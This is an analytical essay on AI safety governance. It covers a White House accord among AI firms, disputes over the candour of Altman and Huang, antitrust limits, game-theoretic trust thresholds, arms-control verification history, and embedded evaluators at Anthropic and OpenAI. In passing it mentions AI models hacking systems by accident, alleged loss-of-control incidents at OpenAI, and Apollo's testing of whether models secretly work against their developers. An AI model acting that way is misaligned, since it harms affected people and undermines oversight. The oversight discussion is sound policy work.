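### The White House accord

Five chief executives signed the accord: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed instead of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's Lisa Su attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The lack of signatures from Microsoft and Amazon is a large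 gap, because both companies train models and supply computing power to other developers. No Chinese or European company signed.

The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other two and makes sure the company fixes any problems

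The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company could hire engineers to attack its models for six months while another paid a consultant to read its policies for a week, and both could say they had kept the promise.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The government might still act against a company that lied about it, for example by telling customers that an auditor had checked controls no auditor had seen. That would not help if a company announced that it was leaving.

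### Whom does a signature bind?

A contract that a chief executive has authority to sign normally binds the company even after she leaves. The accord is not a contract. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories committed their companies and not just themselves, but a successor could drop the commitment without breaking any law.

The chief executives also promised a board committee, which only a board can set up. Zuckerberg can count on his board's agreement because he holds most of Meta's shareholder votes, but Google's founders, not Pichai, hold most of the votes in its parent company. Investors did not sign the accord and can elect directors who think it costs too much. A published board resolution adopting the accord would help a little, because a new chief executive would have to ask the board to reverse it.

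Nvidia's Huang resigned 44 days after he signed the accord. The company said it expected its operations, customer commitments and product plans to continue without interruption, but it did not mention the accord in its announcement.

### Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire the employees. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

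The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require it to remove him. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. Two directors who had joined as part of the deal for Altman's return oversaw the review. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the summary does not settle whether Altman misled the old board.

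The accusations later became more specific. Helen Toner, a former director, said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Ilya Sutskever, another former director, testified in October 2025 that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said much of the memo relied on what a colleague, Mira Murati, had told him.

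Altman has apologised for how he handled a dispute with Toner. In January 2025 he called the whole episode a failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself. He did not admit to lying in either statement.

Sutskever gave his testimony in a lawsuit brought by Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a promise to keep OpenAI a charity. The case went to trial in California in April 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, the judge accepted that finding, and Musk said he would appeal.

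Altman won the case on a question of timing. It left sworn accusations about his honesty on the record without deciding whether they were true. If true, they would matter to a negotiating partner because they concern what he told people who were entitled to rely on him.

### Jensen Huang

Huang kept appearing when Trump met China's president, though he did not negotiate for the United States. Trump called him on the day the American delegation left for Beijing in May 2026, and Huang joined the presidential plane in Alaska, according to a source quoted in Mint's *Trump’s China visit*. Nvidia said he was there to "support America and the administration's goals". It also wanted to sell its H200 chips in China, a market Huang had valued at $50 billion.

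Jensen Huang attended the state dinner for Xi in Washington in September. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) described him as a key go-between for Washington and Beijing on AI policy. Huang had resigned by the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. The New York Times did not expect him at Trump's side, according to Political Wire's *Nvidia Fallout Looms Over Trump-Xi Meeting* (2026).

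The main allegation is that China recruited Alice Huang to spy on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, and possibly to influence policy. She is not related to him and was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported in late October that American intelligence officials believed the allegation. NPR could not independently confirm it (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal*, 2026), and China's foreign ministry called it baseless.

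On 12 November, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not established whether she was a spy, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. Four days later, Stanton (2026) noted in *Trump Asia trip* that no public evidence showed that Huang had knowingly helped Chinese intelligence, or that she had influenced Nvidia's decisions or American policy. US officials have also investigated Megaspeed over possible chip smuggling, and it denies wrongdoing.

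When industry leaders' records are disputed, a company should be represented by someone with the authority to commit it and a record of keeping similar commitments. Governments should separate documented findings from allegations when they judge that record, and give the most weight to conduct that bears on the agreement, such as whether the person has disclosed safety problems or met earlier pledges. The agreement should also bind the company rather than the individual and provide for independent verification, so that it depends less on any one leader's credibility.

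Huang said he had not thought the woman was a spy and did not believe he had ever given her confidential information, according to his prepared remarks in Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Tells House Panel He Did Not Believe Woman With* (2026). He insisted that Nvidia had obeyed export law and had not knowingly diverted chips to China. Two days later he acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers had got Nvidia chips into China, and blamed a complicated supply chain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

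Nvidia's independent directors hired a former acting US attorney to investigate, and he has not published any conclusions so far. In early December the company told regulators that the investigation had identified "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting, but that finding does not establish what Huang did.

For a negotiating partner, the most worrying claim about Jensen Huang may concern his candour. According to Outlook India's *Jensen Huang Resigns As Nvidia CEO After Affair Allegations And Board Probe*, Bloomberg reported that Huang denied the allegations when Nvidia questioned him from late 2025 onwards. He reportedly admitted the relationship only after a newspaper called it romantic and Nvidia's top lawyer came to his house. If this is accurate, he misled Nvidia about a possible security risk for about a year.

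### How Huang came back

On 17 November Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", according to Gulf News' *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief*. Five days later Trump publicly called for Huang's return, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). The board reinstated Huang the next day.

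Nvidia said that its directors were satisfied with Huang's candour and that senior government officials had given them confidence that he posed no security risk. Huang testified that Vice President JD Vance made the offer of reassurance by phone. He denied that Trump had pressured the board. Trump told CNBC that the directors were easy to convince once the share price started dropping, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

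This makes Huang an awkward representative in talks with Washington. The administration vouched for him before his company had finished investigating, so it would be embarrassed if the investigation went badly. Members of Congress from both parties objected to his return, and some of them want tighter export controls. They could block any law that an agreement with him required.

### The person and the office

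OpenAI's board removed its chief executive and Nvidia's board accepted its chief executive's resignation, but neither decision lasted two weeks. Employees and an investor helped reverse OpenAI's decision, and the president of the United States helped reverse Nvidia's. A government that had relied on either board's formal authority would have misjudged who was in control. Bypassing the person in control might have produced an agreement that nobody carried out, as bypassing Milošević at Dayton might have.

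An agreement that depended on Altman or Huang personally would have lost its industry representative overnight. Suppose Nvidia and the Commerce Department had agreed to report stolen chips to each other, and the agreement listed only Huang's phone number. A call on 13 November would have reached Huang, who no longer had the authority to stop a shipment. If the agreement had named the position of chief executive instead, the call would have gone to Colette Kress, the finance chief, who was running Nvidia in the interim.

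Some companies are hard to separate from their leaders. At Nvidia, Huang has about 60 people reporting directly to him and has named no successor. Trump said that without Huang, "I don't believe you have much of a company". Nvidia reported better results than analysts expected while Huang was out, but they covered a quarter that had ended before he left. He was out for eleven days, which was too short a time to show whether the company could manage without him.

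### Other possible representatives

The ratings in this table are rough judgements about a typical American developer.

| Representative | Mandate | Control | Record | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can usually sign for the company | High while in office | Often disputed | High, because governments need results |
| Board committee | Strong if the full board approves | Can give orders but relies on managers for information | Short | Probably good |
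| Safety staff | Only what executives delegate | Can test a model but seldom stop its release | Varies by person | High on technical questions |
| Frontier Model Forum | Limited, from its members | None over its members | Mostly sharing information | Good among members |
| Employees who sign statements | None beyond themselves | Low, unless many threaten to leave | Varies by person | High with critics, low with management |

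No option in the table is good on every criterion. A board committee comes closest, and the accord requires the companies to have one. But the directors who removed Altman did not foresee that the staff would side with him, and a committee that meets four times a year may know even less about what engineers are doing.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, so it includes two important companies that stayed out of the accord. The forum cannot make a member stop training a model, but its members have agreed to share information about flaws and threats, so it would be a sensible place to write a common definition of an incident.

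Employees can speak for themselves, as the signatories of the statement "Pacing the Frontier" did. A government can learn from their signatures what some well-informed people think, but the signatures don't commit any company. The staff who threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023 had far more power, but they used it to bring back its chief executive. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

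A government could ask both the chief executive and the chair of the board committee to sign the agreement. It could also name someone on the safety staff as the daily contact. The chief executive can make the company act, and the committee chair's signature would give the next chief executive less excuse to treat the agreement as a predecessor's personal promise.

### Should companies negotiate at all?

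Many critics would answer that companies should obey rules rather than bargain over them, just as drivers obey speed limits they didn't negotiate. Companies that help write their own rules have an interest in making them weak, or so expensive to follow that smaller competitors give up. The public also didn't elect Altman or Huang to decide how much risk it should bear.

Governments have acted on this objection before. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires its members to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's commercial interests.

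The usual argument for including AI companies is that they have the knowledge and the systems. Officials who wrote a rule about testing without talking to the people who run the tests might require something useless or impossible. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem, because inspectors would have to enter commercial factories. They consulted chemical companies, and some companies let governments hold practice inspections at their plants. But states signed the treaty, and the companies had to obey the laws that followed.

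An effective tobacco treaty would have reduced tobacco companies' sales, whereas few chemical companies wanted to sell nerve gas. AI companies fall between these two cases. None of them wants its models to hack a stranger's computers by accident, so their advice on detecting such incidents is worth having, but their advice on when to pause deserves much more suspicion because they all want to sell more capable models.

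The objection is persuasive where a government can pass a law and enforce it. For now, though, American officials can usually only ask a developer to hold back a dangerous model. A negotiated agreement is a poor substitute for a law, but officials would have less influence if they refused to negotiate.

### What competition law allows

Even if AI companies all want to slow down, it may be illegal for them to agree to do so. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back their next models for six months, a court could treat this as rivals jointly cutting output. Customers would have fewer products to choose from and might pay more for the old ones.

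Good motives might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court did not accept that competition itself was too dangerous.

Such strictness makes sense because rivals can also agree to be less careful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that met to set safety standards could likewise settle on the lowest standard that suited them all.

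The four layers of the White House accord carry little legal risk, because each company builds its own controls. The regular meetings need more care. Engineers can probably compare ways of detecting a hacking attempt, but executives who compared release dates would be in legal danger, and Trump's signature does not protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

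Anthropic's delay in November raised no antitrust problem because the company acted alone. Companies that want to act together can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue, although a favourable answer would not stop a customer or a foreign regulator from suing. Congress could also exempt safety agreements or require the pause by law. Rivals can generally lobby together for such a law, even if they could not lawfully agree to the same pause among themselves.

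## How can an agreement work with a counterpart that is only partly trusted?

No government or company that could sign an AI safety agreement has a record good enough to make checks unnecessary, but an agreement may still be worth signing. How much trust it requires depends on what one side gains if the other complies and what it loses if the other cheats, and negotiators can change both.

### How much trust is enough?

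Suppose Arvia gains *B* from an agreement if Belland complies, loses *L* if Belland cheats, and gets nothing without an agreement. If Belland complies with probability *p*, signing is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* to Arvia on average. This is above zero only when

*p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*).

With *B* = 10 and *L* = 40, Arvia should sign only if it thinks the chance that Belland will comply is above 0.80. Belland has broken one promise and kept three, so its chance of keeping the next is about 0.75, and Arvia should refuse.

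Inspections that catch cheating three times in four, early enough to cut the loss from 40 to 4, would reduce Arvia's average loss from cheating to 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 40 = 13. The threshold would then fall to 13/23, or about 0.57, so Arvia could sign even though Belland is no more trustworthy than before.

Inspections have to be quick to have this effect. If inspectors catch as many breaches but too late to prevent any damage, the threshold stays at 0.80, although the risk of exposure might still deter Belland. False alarms raise the threshold. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest Belland one time in ten and the agreement collapses before Arvia gains anything, Arvia's average gain drops to 9 and the threshold rises to 0.59.

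Such checks are not enough when the potential loss is very large. If a breach would cause a loss of 10,000, the threshold is 0.999, and inspections that prevented all the damage three times in four would lower it only to 0.996. But *L* measures the loss compared with having no agreement. If Belland would train a dangerous model with or without an agreement, the harm from that model does not count towards *L*, which includes only what Arvia gave up or failed to guard against because it believed Belland's promise.

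### Starting small

A smaller agreement requires just as much trust. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 4, the threshold is still 0.80. But the loss from discovering that Belland cheats is now a tenth as large, which is the main argument for reaching a large agreement in stages.

Suppose Arvia thinks there is a 0.7 chance that Belland is honest and will always comply, and that otherwise it will cheat at every opportunity. Signing the full agreement at once would lose Arvia 5 on average. A trial at a tenth of the size would lose it only 0.5 on average, and Arvia would learn whether Belland is honest. Arvia could then sign the full agreement only if Belland had complied, which would add an average gain of 7. The two stages together are therefore worth 6.5 on average.

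But a dishonest Belland might also behave well during the trial. If there is a 50% chance that it would, compliance raises the probability that Belland is honest to about 0.82, barely enough to sign. If it would always behave well, compliance doesn't change the probability at all.

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) offers a partial solution. He argues that states can reassure each other with costly signals, which are concessions that a trustworthy state would make for the sake of later cooperation but that would be too damaging for a state planning to exploit its partner. An honest Belland might lose 3 from the disruption of admitting inspectors to a computing centre, while a Belland with a secret training run would lose 25. If deceiving Arvia later is worth only 20 to the dishonest Belland, it will turn the inspectors away.

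Kydd uses the theory to explain the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections, withdrew from Afghanistan and announced in 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, steps an expansionist leader would have been unlikely to take. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth put more weight on Soviet economic decline. If Gorbachev had to cut the army anyway, he gave up less than it appeared, and the cuts were weaker evidence of his intentions.

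### What states do about unreliable allies

Governments ask for more safeguards from partners with bad records but do not always get them. Michaela Mattes tested this in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, using alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001. Alliances with past violators included extra safeguards, such as links to other issues and joint institutions, chiefly when the partners had similar power. Mattes argues that a major power may not need a weak ally's help enough to bother with safeguards, and a minor power that wants them cannot make the stronger state agree.

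The United States and China are close enough in power to demand safeguards from each other. An agency that can only ask an AI company for access is in a weaker position, like a minor power dealing with a major one.

States also hedge against an unreliable ally by having others. Narang and LeVeck compare this to an investor who limits the danger of a risky share by owning several others. It works best if the partners fail for different reasons. If each of two allies has a 30% chance of deserting, both will desert 9% of the time if their decisions are independent, but 30% of the time if the same crisis would make both desert. Narang and LeVeck therefore warn against simply adding allies exposed to the same regional shocks.

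Hedging would help a country that wanted early warnings about dangerous models, since one honest warning might be enough. It would help much less with a ban on building them, because a single breach might cause the harm. If five countries each comply independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all five comply is only 59%.

### The Soviet radar and the missile treaty

The United States signed one of its most successful arms agreements with the Soviet Union while the Soviets were violating another. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, but in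 October 1989 their foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty, and they dismantled it.

Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev had meanwhile signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, while the radar dispute was still unresolved. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted missiles at declared bases, observed their destruction and kept a permanent watch at the gates of one missile factory in each country. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

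Each verification method suited what it had to verify. A satellite can find a radar the size of an office block years before it can operate, but it cannot count missiles inside a shed. Cheating could also do only limited harm, because a few hidden missiles would have added little to the thousands of nuclear weapons both countries were keeping.

Neither check was complete. The satellites found the radar quickly, but Moscow took another six years to admit the violation. The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Inspectors might have missed it even if they had stayed, since they had the right to inspect only declared sites.

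### North Korea's frozen reactor

The same weakness did more damage in North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. Each side's obligations came in stages. North Korea did not have to let inspectors work out how much plutonium it had already made until much of the first new reactor was complete, but it had to do so before receiving the key nuclear parts.

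Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed the freeze for eight years. North Korea never finished the larger reactors, which could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But the inspectors could not search the rest of the country, where North Korea was secretly working on enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. American intelligence agencies uncovered this work, and American officials confronted North Korea about it in October 2002.

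The United States had fallen behind on its commitments too. Oil shipments often arrived late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002. After the accusation, the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, restarted the old reactor and tested a bomb in 2006.

Critics of the American response point out that the uranium programme was probably years from producing a weapon, while the spent fuel under seal at Yongbyon held enough plutonium for several. By ending the oil shipments, the United States lost a working check on that plutonium. Defenders of the response reply that continuing the shipments would have rewarded cheating. The agreement gave little guidance because it did not specify which obligations would still apply if one side broke one of its own. An AI agreement could specify,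 for instance, that after a breach Arvia may suspend a shipment of chips but Belland must still admit inspectors.

### Computing centres and training runs

A large AI data centre is easy to find, since it needs as much power as a city and its cooling equipment shows up on satellite images. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) describes ten possible checks. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and customs data, do not require the other side's permission. Others require inspectors on site or chips that can report their own location or activity.

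Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check a developer's training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they are processing. The developer would keep records detailed enough for an inspector to check that the declared training run produced those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could assemble a hidden stock.

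Under such a system, random checks can detect cheating even when inspectors examine only a small share of the chips. If Belland secretly uses 500 of its 10,000 declared chips for a forbidden run, an inspector who examines 50 at random has about a 92% chance of picking at least one of them. If Belland uses only chips it never declared, the chance is zero, which is the Yongbyon problem again. Checks on large training runs could also miss dangerous improvements that need little computing power.

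*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent approaches to verification, so one could catch what another missed. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. An agreement signed now would have to rely mostly on satellites, trade and power records, informants and whatever visits each side allowed.

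### Incident reports and audits

Incident reports are easy to demand but hard to check, because a company can report only what it has noticed. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first disclosed the July attack, but an incident confined to a company's own servers has no outside victim to report it. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta still has to prove this. The US-China incident channel will have the same problem, since neither government can pass on what its companies have missed or concealed.

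Outside investigators can fill part of the gap. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that those who examined the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators themselves admitted in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

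Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of frontier developers. An auditor could check whether a company ran its tests before a release, who approved the release, and whether promised security measures exist. But an audit against a company's own framework is only as strict as that framework, and many frameworks are vague.

A company may have more than one safety framework. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's AI safety law, SB 53, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi takes this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and another "for real". Having two documents need not be deceptive, but an auditor who checked only one could miss a breach of the other.

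An auditor can confirm that a company did the tests it promised, but a clean audit would not prove that the model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the specific settings of the test. The auditor may still not know how the model will behave once customers use it.

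### Has Anthropic kept its pledge on evaluators?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

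This comes close to the pledge for one evaluator, but the others have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

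METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risks from automating AI research were low and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

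Readers cannot check all of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, and a government could ask to see the evidence in confidence. McCandlish also said the assessment began well before the pledge and was separate from it, so it doesn't show what the embedded team can do.

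### Has OpenAI?

OpenAI named four embedded assessors on 16 November. The table summarises their work and its main limits, based on the Mother Jones report and OpenAI's terms as quoted and discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
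| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Examine the inside of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

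These projects are useful but are not what Altman promised. The assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

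Apollo secured the right to explain its limits publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the pilot. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Employees may also be afraid to talk to assessors. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the dispute gives other employees reason to be careful about what they tell assessors.

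In Arvia's terms, such restrictions reduce the chance of catching a breach. If that chance fell from three in four to one in four, the expected loss from cheating would rise from 13 to 31 and the threshold from 0.57 to about 0.76, nearly as high as with no checks. thezvi also points out that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what a negotiating partner would most want to know.

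The Chinese government would have little reason to rely on evaluators chosen by American companies. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent their own inspectors to the other's sites. But Chinese inspectors with an employee's access to Anthropic would learn what the US government wants to keep from them. An agreement between the two governments would therefore probably need narrower checks that reveal less, such as the chip snapshots.

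Embedded evaluators also cannot stop anything. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its practices. Even that power helps only if regulators use it. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

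The legislation Amodei outlined on 30 November would require embedded evaluators and safety testing, and would let the government block models it considered unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Until Congress passes a similar law, an evaluator who finds a dangerous training run at an American company can tell the managers and, within the redaction rules, the public, but the managers decide whether to stop the run.
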